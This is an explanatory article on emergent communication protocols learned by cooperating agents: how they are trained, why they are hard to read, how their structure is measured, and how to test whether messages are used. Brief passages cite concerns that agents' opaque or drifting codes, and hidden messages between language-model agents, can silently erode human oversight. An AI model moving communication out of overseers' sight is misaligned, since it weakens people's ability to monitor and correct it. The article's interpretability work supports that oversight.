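# Making learned communication protocols interpretable, and what it costs in task performance

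## What learned protocols are and why they are hard to read

A learned communication protocol, or emergent language, is a mapping between situations and messages that artificial agents develop while they train together on a shared task. The agents start with meaningless symbols, a task in which one agent needs to know what only another can see, and a reward for solving it. If training succeeds, the symbols come to carry the information the task requires. The basic setting goes back to a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, in which a sender knows the state of the world and a receiver must act on the sender's signal alone. Researchers began training deep neural networks on such games around 2016, and *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) surveys the ten years since.

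Agents using these codes often solve the task almost perfectly, but a person cannot understand the codes by looking at them. How much that matters depends on who else has to deal with the agents. A human teammate has to understand a robot's message before acting on it. An engineer needs to know what messages the agents exchanged before a failure, and *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists error diagnosis and the detection of malicious behaviour among the tasks that an opaque protocol makes harder. An agent from a different training run cannot read the code either. Agents that start out in plain language can also drift away from it, as Facebook's negotiation chatbots did in 2017. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this can happen without any intent to evade oversight, and that the resulting loss of oversight can be gradual and silent.

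### Three tasks

The simplest task is the referential game. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, used photographs of 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars. In each round both agents get the same two pictures, say a cat and a car, but only the sender knows that the cat is the target. The sender transmits one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver, which gets the pictures in random order, then picks one. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if it picks the cat and 0 if it picks the car, which is called the distractor. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, made the game much harder by using 127 distractors and showing the sender only the target. Their sender could use messages of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000.

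In a reconstruction game, the receiver must rebuild the object from the message instead of choosing it from a set of candidates. In a variant from *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2020), the sender gets an eight-bit number, and the receiver gets some of its last bits and must output all eight. The successful codes carried little more than the bits the receiver lacked, although the sender always had all eight. An eavesdropper therefore cannot recover the full number from such a message without knowing the bits the receiver already had.

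Communication can also be one part of a larger task. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, put agents on a plane with coloured landmarks and gave each a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to the green landmark. Every agent had its own rotated frame of reference, so sending coordinates was useless. At each time step, an agent could move and also emit one of 20 symbols. Communication raised the test reward from -0.920 to -0.392 (nearer zero is better). The code was unusually easy to read, with separate symbols for actions, landmark colours and agents, but training included a penalty on large vocabularies, so this readability cannot be attributed to task reward alone. When there was only one landmark, the agents developed no symbol for it.

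### How training produces a code

One round of training in the referential game runs like this:

1. The sender's network takes in the target and outputs a probability for every symbol in the vocabulary.
2. The sender draws a symbol from those probabilities. For a longer message it repeats the draw, each time taking account of the symbols so far.
3. The receiver's network takes in the message and the candidates and picks one.
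4. Both agents get the same reward, which depends on whether the pick was right.
5. An optimiser adjusts the weights of both networks so that success becomes more likely.

Backpropagation trains the receiver in the usual way, by tracing the error back through the network to find which direction to move each weight. It fails for the sender at the step where a symbol is drawn from the sender's probabilities. A slight change in the sender's weights changes those probabilities slightly, but the symbol either stays the same or switches to a different one. Where it stays the same, the derivative is zero, so backpropagation gives no direction in which to move those weights.

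REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning rule from 1992, does without the slope. It estimates the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the sender's weights $\phi$ as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\ell(m)-b)\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(m\mid t)\right]$$

where $t$ is the target, $m$ the message drawn, $\ell(m)$ the loss that followed and $b$ a running average of past losses. In words: try a message, see how it went, and make it more probable if it did better than average and less probable if it did worse. This is correct on average, but any single try is very noisy, and there are a lot of messages to try. Fourteen symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow $10^{56}$. Meanwhile the receiver keeps changing too, so a message that failed yesterday may work today.

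The main alternative replaces the draw with a smooth imitation of it. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, proposed the version that most of this field adopted. For each symbol $k$ with probability $p_k$, take a random number $u_k$ between 0 and 1, turn it into noise $g_k = -\log(-\log u_k)$, and compute

$$w_k = \frac{\exp((\log p_k + g_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau)}$$

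Picking the symbol with the largest $\log p_k + g_k$ would be an exact random draw from the sender's probabilities. The formula replaces that pick with a weighted blend of all symbols, which gradients can pass through. When the temperature $\tau$ is near zero, almost all the weight is on one symbol, and higher temperatures spread it more evenly.

But a blend can carry far more information than a symbol, and agents can learn to rely on the extra information. Havrylov and Titov found that communication success dropped by up to 20% when agents trained on blends had to use discrete symbols at test time. They addressed this with the straight-through version, in which the sender transmits a discrete symbol during training but the gradient is calculated as if it had sent the blend. This makes the gradient slightly wrong. According to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), a lower temperature reduces this bias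 but makes the estimate noisier. The error seems tolerable in practice. Havrylov and Titov found that, after the first 400 updates, their approximate gradient pointed in broadly the same direction as the true one more than 99% of the time.

Straight-through Gumbel-softmax is the sensible default when messages have several symbols and gradients can flow from the receiver back to the sender. In Havrylov and Titov's experiments, REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates and did better only with one-symbol messages. In the number game of Kharitonov and colleagues, more than half of the runs with Gumbel-softmax blends succeeded, compared with about a fifth with REINFORCE. REINFORCE is the fallback when no gradient is available, for instance because the receiver is a person. Bailey and colleagues find that neither method clearly produces more readable codes, since structured codes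 have emerged under both.

Whichever method trains the agents, it is easy to miss that the receiver is ignoring the sender's messages, because the messages can still vary with the sender's input. This happened when Kharitonov and colleagues gave the receiver the entire number. Shuffling the messages at random did not change performance. This test is worth running before trying to decode a protocol.

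### Why the reward leaves the code arbitrary

The training reward depends on what the receiver does, not on the message's form. If the sender swaps two symbols and the receiver swaps its interpretation of them, the score stays the same. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, describe the result as many equivalent but mutually incompatible solutions. Which one a pair of agents learns depends on chance factors in training, such as the random starting weights.

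Some of these solutions are much easier to read than others. Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues (2021), in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*, illustrate this with four objects and messages of two symbols:

| Object | Structured code | Permuted code |
|---|---|---|
| red square | aa | aa |
| red circle | ba | bb |
| green square | ab | ab |
| green circle | bb | ba |

In the structured code, the first symbol gives the shape and the second gives the colour, so someone who has worked out three of the messages can guess the fourth. The permuted code swaps the messages for the two circles. Its first symbol still gives the shape, but its second is now "a" for red squares and green circles and "b" for green squares and red circles, a grouping that human languages have no word for. Both codes give every object its own message, and agents can earn full reward with either.

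Structured codes are also rare. Of the 24 ways to assign these four messages to these four objects, 8 are structured by colour and shape. With five colours, five shapes and an alphabet of five symbols, there are $25!$ one-to-one codes, about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$. Only 28,800 of them are structured, so a code chosen at random would almost certainly not be.

Kuciński and colleagues prove that balanced training data cannot create a preference for the readable code. If every combination of features is equally common, permuting the combinations leaves the distribution unchanged, so nothing in the data distinguishes colour and shape, the "real" features, from the mixed one. The preference has to come from elsewhere, such as the network architecture, the loss function or the channel.

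Real networks are biased in this way, so some codes are more likely to emerge than others. Lazaridou and colleagues compared two senders that differed only in architecture. One had a built-in tendency to compare the two pictures feature by feature; it used 58 of 100 available symbols and reached 100% success. The generic one reached 99% with two symbols. They then grouped objects by the symbol the sender most often used for them and measured how well the groups matched 20 everyday categories, such as mammals or weapons. The match was 46% for the first sender and 21% for the second, so the two differed by only one point in success but by much more in readability. The generic sender's two symbols seemed to mean roughly "living" and "non-living", but that can't fully explain its success, because many pairs contain two animals or two tools. Presumably the symbol describes how the target differs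 from the particular distractor, which makes any fixed dictionary misleading.

Recent results suggest that independently learned protocols differ in more than their labels. In a task where messages help steer a vehicle towards a goal, *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) reports a success rate of 0.980 for agents paired with their training partners and 0.144 for agents paired with independently trained ones. If the codes were permutations of each other, a suitable relabelling would restore the score, but the authors could not construct one that did. The messages carried a mixture of where the goal lay and which way to steer, in about equal measure, so looking for either meaning alone would have missed about half of the content.

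### What "interpretable" can mean

Papers in this field apply the word to at least three properties, and a code can have one of them without the others.

One is regular structure. The structured code above is compositional because a message's meaning follows from the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Researchers often measure this by topographic similarity, the degree to which similar meanings get similar messages.

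Another is decodability, meaning that an outsider who sees the messages can work out the situations that prompted them. The outsider may be a person or a "probe", a small classifier trained afterwards to do this. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) reports a probe that identified an agent's situation from its learned symbols 58% of the time. Chance was 25%, and a human-designed protocol allowed 100%.

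A protocol can also use human words with their usual meanings. Lazaridou and colleagues had their sender alternate between the game and a picture-naming task, so that its symbols acquired English labels. They then showed people the sender's word and a pair of pictures, mostly of things outside the naming task. People picked the right picture 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The permuted code fails as a compositional code for colour and shape, yet a dictionary with four entries decodes it completely. Such dictionaries become impractical when there are millions of situations, which is the main reason to care about structure. Messages in human words can also mislead by seeming readable when they aren't. Havrylov and Titov point out that if training only pushes messages towards the statistics of English, the word "red" may end up standing for blue. This is arguably worse than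 gibberish, because the reader thinks they have understood.

A claim that a method makes a protocol "more interpretable" is incomplete without the test used to measure interpretability. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, note that even the common intuition that emergent codes are easier to interpret than continuous vectors still needed empirical proof. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) still calls interpretability a notable gap in the literature.

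### What a readable code can cost

The loss in task performance is the drop in reward or accuracy compared with the same agents trained without the intervention. This drop can occur in situations the agents met in training or in held-out ones, such as a blue cube when training covered only blue spheres and red cubes. An intervention can also slow training, or require longer messages and more computation once the system is running.

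Making a protocol more interpretable can affect task success and training speed differently. When Havrylov and Titov pushed their agents' messages towards the statistics of English, communication success on new images fell from 95.65% to 52.51%, but training finished in 11,600 updates instead of 27,600. Structure also doesn't reliably improve performance on held-out cases. Bailey and colleagues cite experiments in which agents generalised without a measurably compositional code, and others in which compositionality was not enough for generalisation. They also cite evidence that a compositional code sometimes needs more bandwidth than an unstructured one, so a channel that is too narrow rules it out.

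Making a code more readable can reduce task performance, leave it unchanged, or improve it. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* found an efficiency penalty of about 50% for agents that had to use the human-designed protocol instead of developing their own. With picture naming, Lazaridou and colleagues' agents still reached full coordination, and the match between their symbols and everyday categories rose to 70%. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents outperformed those with emergent codes, and coped better with new partners, when they also learned to produce and interpret human-language descriptions of what they observed.

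These results are compatible because they come from different tasks and codes. A fixed protocol limits what agents can express, while descriptions of the surroundings give them extra training data. In the case where interpretability did not reduce performance, the agents had a hundred symbols available and only two pictures to tell apart. Two symbols were nearly enough to win, so the other ninety-eight could be used to make the code easier for people to read.

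## Measuring structure in the messages

Regular structure is the easiest kind of interpretability to put a number on, because the calculation needs only a list of objects and the messages the sender uses for them. Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen scores, most of them between 2018 and 2020, and the scores can disagree about which of two codes has more structure. Three tiny codes are enough to show why:

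| Object | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | aa | aa | rc |
| red square | ab | ab | rs |
| blue circle | ba | bb | cb |
| blue square | bb | ba | bs |

Code A is structured, with the colour first and the shape second. Code B swaps code A's messages for the two blue objects, so only its first symbol still stands for an attribute. Code C has one symbol for each property (r, b, c and s) but puts the shape first for blue circles. Agents could reach perfect accuracy with any of the three.

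### Topographic similarity

Topographic similarity is the most common score. Brighton and Kirby introduced it in 2006, in work on how human language might have evolved, and *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) applied it to neural agents. For every pair of objects, count the attributes in which they differ. Then count the edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions of single symbols) that it takes to turn one object's message into the other's. The score is the Spearman correlation $\rho$, which compares rankings instead of raw values, between the two lists of distances:

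$$\text{topsim}=\rho\big(d_{\text{meaning}}(x_i,x_j),\; d_{\text{message}}(m_i,m_j)\big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i<j$$

Four objects make six pairs:

| Pair | Attributes that differ | Edits, code A | Edits, code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
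| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Code A's edits match the attribute differences exactly, so its score is 1. Code B's score comes from ranking the values in each column. Each column has four 1s and two 2s, and tied values share their average rank, so a 1 gets rank 2.5 and a 2 gets rank 5.5. These ranks are 1 below and 2 above the mean rank of 3.5. Multiplying the two deviations for each pair and adding up the products gives -6. A perfect match would give 12, so code B scores -6/12 = -0.5.

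A negative score here means the code has no structure of this kind. Of the 24 one-to-one codes for these objects, the 8 structured ones score 1 and the other 16 score -0.5, so the average is zero.

Topographic similarity is a poor guide to what kind of structure a code has. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) built two small codes by hand that both scored 0.75. One relied mostly on symbol position, while the other had a dedicated symbol for every value and largely ignored position. A third code, in which each position encoded only one attribute, scored just 0.82 because it used two symbols for one attribute and one for the other.

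The score also depends on the channel. Chaabouni and colleagues found that it fell as they gave agents more possible messages. If a narrower channel raises the score, part of the increase may therefore come from the way the score works rather than from more structure in the protocol.

### Which symbol carries what

Chaabouni and colleagues proposed two stricter scores. Positional disentanglement is high when each position in the message is about one attribute only. It uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(s_j)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about which symbol will appear in position $j$. The mutual information $I(s_j;a)$ is the part of that uncertainty that goes away once attribute $a$ is known. For messages of length $L$,

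$$\text{posdis}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{I(s_j;a_1^j)-I(s_j;a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}$$

where $a_1^j$ is the attribute that position $j$ is most informative about and $a_2^j$ is the runner-up. The sum leaves out positions where the symbol never changes.

In code A, the first symbol carries one bit about colour and none about shape, and its entropy is one bit, so position 1 scores $(1-0)/1=1$. The second symbol carries one bit about shape and none about colour, so position 2 also scores 1, and the average is 1. In code B, position 1 again scores 1. The second symbol is equally likely to be "a" or "b" given the colour alone or the shape alone, so position 2 scores 0 and the average is 0.5. Unlike topographic similarity, this score gives code B credit for its first symbol, which still has a fixed meaning.

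Bag-of-symbols disentanglement ignores order. It replaces the symbol in position $j$ with $n_j$, the number of times the $j$-th symbol of the vocabulary occurs in the message, and averages over the whole vocabulary $V$:

$$\text{bosdis}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\frac{I(n_j;a_1^j)-I(n_j;a_2^j)}{H(n_j)}$$

Code C scores 1 because the count of each symbol determines exactly one attribute. The tidy code A scores 0 because it uses "a" for both red and circle, so the number of a's in a message is equally informative about color and shape. The scrambled code B scores higher, at 0.33, because its two circles happen to have doubled symbols (aa and bb) and its squares have mixed ones, so counting symbols reveals the shape.

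Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, had earlier proposed context independence, which measures how close a code comes to having one symbol per concept and one concept per symbol:

$$\text{CI}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C} p(s^c\mid c)\;p(c\mid s^c)$$

Here $C$ is the set of concepts, such as "red" or "circle", and $s^c$ is the symbol that most strongly predicts concept $c$. The probabilities come from an early machine translation method that uses many sentence pairs to estimate which words correspond. Code C scores 1. Code A scores 0.5, because "red" always goes with "a" but "a" goes with "red" only half the time.

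In Bogin and colleagues' experiments, one protocol for five colours and three numbers scored 0.74. Its "7" always meant yellow and its "8" always meant blue, but the sender did not always use "8" for blue. A fixed code with a different random string for each task scored only 0.09 to 0.17. The score depends on the sizes of the vocabulary and the concept set, so Bogin and colleagues compare only set-ups in which both are the same.

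Both disentanglement scores measure whether each symbol encodes a single attribute, but not whether the message covers every attribute. A sender that transmits "aa" for anything red and "bb" for anything blue gets a perfect positional score even though its messages leave out shape. The scores are therefore meaningful only alongside task accuracy.

### Rebuilding messages from parts

Tree reconstruction error takes a more direct route. It measures how well an explicitly compositional code can imitate the real one. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, defines it in these steps:

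1. Write down the true structure $d$ of each object $x$, such as (blue, circle). With more parts this becomes a tree, such as ((red, circle), (blue, square)).
2. Choose a rule $*$ for combining two representations, and a distance $\delta$ between messages.
3. Give every basic concept a vector $\eta$, and build a predicted message $\hat f_\eta(d)$ by combining the vectors in the order the tree prescribes.
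4. Adjust the vectors until the predictions are as close as possible to the sender's real messages $f(x)$.

The error that remains is the score, so lower is better:

$$\text{TRE}=\min_\eta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta\big(f(x_i),\hat f_\eta(d_i)\big)$$

Suppose the rule is addition and the distance counts 2 for each wrong symbol. Code A has an error of 0, because a colour vector can fill the first position and a shape vector the second. Code B has an error of 1, or half a wrong symbol per message, because no sum of a colour vector and a shape vector produces its second symbol.

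The error depends heavily on the combination rule. Andreas proves that an unrestricted rule always gets the error down to zero, provided every object has its own structure, because the rule can store the right message for each combination. Code B is completely described by "the first symbol is the colour, and a doubled symbol means a circle", which a person could learn in a minute, and a rule that can compare colour with shape would also give it an error of zero. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) notes that the evaluator chooses both the rule and the distance, so a reported error means little unless both are stated.

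A useless code can also have a low error. For example, a sender that transmits the same message whatever it sees is trivially easy to imitate. Andreas trained 100 pairs of agents and found that pairs with lower error tended to earn less reward, largely because of strategies like this.

The four scores for the three codes, with addition as the combination rule, are:

| Measure | Code A | Code B | Code C |
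|---|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | 1 | -0.5 | 0.5 |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Tree reconstruction error (0 is best) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Structured codes that score badly

Code C is worrying because reversing the order of symbols in a single message halves its topographic similarity, even though anyone with a four-word dictionary can still read it. Turning "rc" into "cb" takes two edits, as many as for messages with nothing in common, although both contain the symbol for circle. Tree reconstruction error has the same problem when the distance compares messages position by position. If the distance compares symbol counts instead, code C's error drops to zero.

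Synonyms also lower the scores. Suppose a sender using code A picks at random between two symbols for red and between two for blue. The entropy of the first position doubles to two bits, but the symbol still carries only one bit about colour, so that position's disentanglement falls from 1 to 0.5. Topographic similarity falls too, because two messages with the same meaning can now differ.

Negation can change a message's meaning a lot while barely changing its form, since adding "not" is a single edit. It also lowers context independence. If "x" means box and "!x" means circle, then "x" appears in messages about both shapes. Bailey and colleagues cite estimates that between 9% and 32% of English sentences contain a negation, so it is not rare.

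Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, tested the measures on nine codes they had written themselves, so they knew each code's structure. The codes described objects with 25 possible colours and 25 possible shapes. One was like code A, two had no structure, and six combined their parts in more complicated ways. These six included a code with negation, one in which a symbol meant a colour in first place and a shape in second, and one that mentioned only the attribute the situation called for. They applied seven measures, including the five described here and the accuracy of a newly trained receiver on held-out objects. Only tree reconstruction error classified every code correctly. Among the complicated codes, the other structure scores detected structure in only the simplest, such as those with negation or meaningful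 word order.

The result depended on a sensible combination rule. When Korbak and colleagues replaced their linear rule with a small neural network, even the random code got a low error. The result also depends on what counts as compositional. In one of their six codes, each colour and shape has a number, and the first symbol is the difference of the two numbers while the second is their sum (wrapping round at the end of the alphabet). Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, use this kind of code as their example of a non-compositional one, because a reader needs both symbols to work out either attribute. Korbak and colleagues count it as compositional because a systematic rule generates it. Kharitonov and Baroni's stricter definition seems more useful for someone who has to read the messages.

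More recently, researchers have tried to measure the variation itself instead of letting it lower a single score. In 2023, Conklin and Smith proposed separate measures for synonymy (several symbols for one value), homonymy (several values for one symbol), freedom of word order, and entanglement (several attributes sharing the same positions). *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) argues that a language can have completely free word order and still be clearly compositional, and that even high entanglement doesn't rule out compositionality. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) reports the first three measures alongside topographic similarity.

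These measures help with diagnosis. Low topographic similarity may be harmless when word order is very free, but when there is a lot of homonymy, readers will often have to guess. So far, the measures have been less helpful for ranking training methods. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) applied all four to protocols for two image datasets and found no clear trend, apart from a small drop in entanglement with one method.

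### Do the scores predict held-out accuracy?

Many researchers cared about compositionality because they expected it to help agents describe new combinations. If it did, training for generalisation would also produce the structure that helps make protocols readable, without extra effort.

Chaabouni and colleagues used a reconstruction game to test whether structured messages generalize better. The objects had two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values. They held out 10% of the combinations and kept only runs that mastered the rest. Held-out accuracy correlated strongly with the number of possible objects (0.86) but hardly at all with structure. Only 4 of 141 settings showed a significant correlation between accuracy and any of their three structure scores. In one setting, codes with more than 98% held-out accuracy had positional disentanglement anywhere from 0.02 to 0.72 and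 topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64.

The count of 4 in 141 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with about ten runs per setting a correlation had to reach roughly 0.8 to be significant. The wide range of scores among near-perfect codes is much stronger evidence, and is enough to show that agents can generalise without the kinds of structure these measures detect.

The reverse relation was stronger, at least for one measure. Among codes with positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90% reached more than 80% held-out accuracy. The figure was 50% for bag-of-symbols disentanglement and only 11% for topographic similarity. High topographic similarity may be more common in the small settings, where few codes generalised.

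Kharitonov and Baroni argue that one can't say whether structure helps without specifying the task. They wrote the sender's code by hand and trained only the receiver. When the receiver had to output the two original attributes, held-out accuracy was 0.97 with a code that used one symbol per attribute and 0.08 with a code that sent their sum and difference. When the receiver had to output the sum and difference instead, accuracy was 0.06 with the first code and 0.97 with the second. On a task that suited neither code, accuracy was zero with both. A code generalises well if its symbols correspond to the values the receiver has to output, which need not be the attributes a person would name.

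Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, accept this point but object to Chaabouni and colleagues' choice of test set. If the held-out combinations are a random sample, every value has appeared in many other combinations during training, and a network can do well without any systematic rule. Auersperger and Pecina therefore included one value in only three training examples and tested the agents on all its other combinations. The agents of Chaabouni and colleagues never passed this test. Agents with a modified attention mechanism sometimes did, and none of the runs that passed had a low score for positional disentanglement or topographic similarity. Many runs with fairly structured messages still failed. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary for good generalisation but not sufficient, the opposite of what Chaabouni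 and colleagues had suggested.

Both findings can be right, because they concern different kinds of novelty. But the evidence for the claim of necessity is limited. All the successful runs used an architecture that the authors had chosen because it favours systematic solutions, so the structure and the success may both come from the architecture. They acknowledge that three examples may also be too few for a network to learn a symbol.

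In later studies, the link between topographic similarity and generalisation seems to depend on the type of input. For objects with listed attributes, Cheng, Rita and Poibeau (2023), in *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication*, cite a correlation of 0.83 between the two, from work that Rita and colleagues published in 2022. For photographs, *Emergent Communication* (2022) found that better generalisation did not come with higher topographic similarity on either celebrity portraits or ImageNet pictures. Measuring the distance between portraits by their labelled attributes instead of by a vision network's output made no difference.

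Bailey and colleagues suggest two reasons. The vision network's measure of similarity between pictures may differ from the one the agents develop, and topographic similarity describes only the sender, while generalisation also depends on the receiver.

Held-out accuracy may be the wrong thing to predict if the goal is interpretability. Chaabouni and colleagues analysed two codes that both exceeded 99% accuracy on held-out objects. The first had a positional disentanglement of 0.70. When they randomised the first of its three symbols, the receiver still got 61% of the objects entirely right, because the other two symbols each mostly stood for one attribute. The second code scored 0.05, and randomising any one symbol left at most 8% of the objects entirely right. The agents did equally well with both codes, but a person could make a fairly useful dictionary only for the first.

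Structure also makes a code easier for newcomers to learn. When Chaabouni and colleagues froze the sender and trained a new receiver with the original architecture, all three structure scores had a correlation of about 0.87 with learning speed. The correlation was only about 0.35 for a receiver with a different architecture, and it often disappeared with messages of 12 symbols. Cheng and colleagues found that networks learning a code by copying tended to need fewer passes through the data when the code had higher topographic similarity. The newcomers in both studies were neural networks, so these results are indirect evidence about people, but they are more relevant to interpretability than held-out accuracy is.

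### Which measure to use

Bailey and colleagues recommend that the field settle on topographic similarity and held-out accuracy. These are already the most common choices, each appearing in 26 of the 35 studies they tabulate. They also want a family of topographic similarity measures that use different distances. Comparing messages as sets of symbols, for example, would return code C's score to 1.

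Their main reason is practical, since nearly all the other measures require the true attributes of every object. Tree reconstruction error also requires the order in which the attributes combine, which is why it has not become the standard even though it performed best in Korbak and colleagues' comparison. Researchers have managed to apply only held-out accuracy and topographic similarity when the attributes are uncertain.

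Even then, someone has to decide which objects count as similar. Bailey and colleagues suggest judging similarity by the agents' own internal representations when the inputs are complex. That may detect structure that a vision network's distances would miss, but a code can then score well by neatly describing features that no person would recognise, which is a drawback for interpretability.

In practice, the choice depends mainly on what is known about the objects and the messages:

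- **Comparing two training methods when the attributes are known:** use topographic similarity and held-out accuracy, with the same distances and the same channel for both methods. Recalculate the score after shuffling the messages among the objects. If it hardly changes, the code has no structure that this measure can detect. If training optimised the score directly, a different measure has to provide the evidence.
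- **Building a dictionary by position, for instance for an operator's display:** use positional disentanglement, and look at each position separately. An average of 0.5 can mean one perfect position and one useless one, as in code B.
- **Messages without a fixed order:** use bag-of-symbols disentanglement or context independence. A low score for a code like A, which reuses symbols in different positions, is a false alarm.
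- **Codes that may contain negation or other complex rules:** use tree reconstruction error with a simple combination rule, and run it on a randomly generated code as well. If the random code also gets a low error, the rule is too flexible.
- **Photographs or other inputs without a list of attributes:** treat topographic similarity as a rough hint at most. A test of whether an outsider can decode the messages is better evidence here.

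## Testing whether outsiders can decode the messages, and at what cost

The structure scores describe only what a sender transmits. An evaluator also has to test whether the messages affect the receiver, whether an outsider can work out what they mean, and how much task performance drops when the protocol is made readable.

### Are the messages used?

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two requirements for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that a message changes what another agent does. Most measures in use at the time detected only signalling. Inferring listening from signalling seemed safe because informative messages earn no reward if nobody uses them.

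Lowe and colleagues found that messages can look meaningful without affecting how well agents play. They had two agents play games in which each picks an action and a table gives both agents' payoffs for every combination. The table changed at random every round. Both agents saw it, sent each other one symbol, and then acted at the same time. In the smallest games, context independence was 0.41, compared with 0.14 for random messages, and an agent's symbol carried information about its own next action. But when the researchers retrained the agents with a random symbol delivered in place of every message, the mutual information between an agent's symbol and its next action fell only from 0.202 to 0.198, and the average reward from 1.43 to 1.42.

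The cause was an architecture in which the same layers fed both the action output and the message output. To support good action choices, those layers had to separate situations by the action they called for, so almost any message computed from them would correlate with the action. This happened even when the message weights were never trained. With separate networks for actions and messages, the mutual information fell to 0.028. The receiver had little to gain from listening, since it could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoff table alone. An analyst could have built an accurate dictionary for these messages without learning anything about how the agents coordinated.

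One way to test whether messages carry useful information is to shuffle real messages between episodes after training, keep everything else the receiver sees the same, and check whether the reward drops. The shuffled messages look normal but no longer fit the situation. Kharitonov and colleagues shuffled messages in their number game, and two studies of language models that exchange internal vectors, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) and *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), use this kind of swap. Shuffling is a better test than setting all messages to zero, which Lowe and colleagues advise against relying on. Neural networks can fail on any input unlike those they trained on, so the reward could drop even if the messages contained nothing useful.

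It matters that the receiver's own observation stays fixed. Suppose a sender always announces its next action and the receiver always picks the best response. Which response is best depends on the payoffs, so over many random games every announcement precedes every response equally often. The correlation between message and response is zero, although the receiver depends on the message completely. Lowe and colleagues therefore calculate the influence of messages within each situation and then average:

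$$\text{CIC}=\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\sum_{m}p(m)\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid o,m)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid o,m)}{\bar\pi(a\mid o)}\right]$$

Here $o$ is what the receiver observes, $p(m)$ is the probability that the sender sends $m$ in that situation, $\pi(a\mid o,m)$ is the probability that the receiver then takes action $a$, and $\bar\pi$ is the average of $\pi$ over the possible messages. The result, called the causal influence of communication, is zero if changing the message never changes the action. In the matrix games, changing the message had practically no effect in 89% of games with two actions per agent and in 99.9% of games with eight.

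In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had four language models play simple games of cooperation and send each other ten numbers before acting. To see whether the models used these messages, the researchers tested whether an agent's action depended on the number it had received most often, then compared the result with the same test on messages shuffled among runs. In single-round games, the dependence was significant in 21 of 60 combinations of model, game and personality. It was significant in 0 of 53 when the numbers came from a random number generator, so the test doesn't seem prone to false positives.

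This is still weaker evidence than a swap. The second agent wrote its numbers after reading the first agent's, so it may have echoed a plan the first agent already had. The dependence was also just as common (23 of 57) when the models had been told to output numbers with no communicative purpose. The models mostly repeated numbers from the payoff table, and Buscemi and colleagues found no obvious mapping from those numbers to a function.

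### Speaking the code back to the receiver

Once the receiver is known to respond to messages, an analyst can use it to test a dictionary built from recorded messages. The analyst writes new messages with the dictionary and checks whether the receiver acts as the dictionary predicts. If an entry is wrong, the receiver's action should differ from the prediction.

Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024), in *Speaking Your Language*, did this for a referential game about position. The receiver saw a long sequence of numbers. The sender saw five neighbouring numbers from it with the target blanked out, so it had to say something like "two to the right of 18". Messages had three symbols from a vocabulary of 26. All 16 pairs of agents exceeded 98% accuracy. The analysis went as follows:

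1. Record the sender's messages together with what it saw.
2. For each message, or part of a message, $x$ and each possible meaning $y$, calculate how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

$$\text{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\log\dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\log p(x,y)}$$

3. Enter the pair in the dictionary if the value exceeds a threshold. It is 1 when the two always occur together and 0 when they are independent.
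4. Generate new situations that the dictionary can describe, write the messages and give them to the receiver.

A receiver that guessed would be right 20% of the time. The results varied widely with the type of message:

| What the analysts' messages contained | Mean accuracy | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase for a target at or next to an end of the sequence | 90% ± 3 | 94% |
| A fixed phrase for one number in one place | 36% ± 0.4 | 37% |
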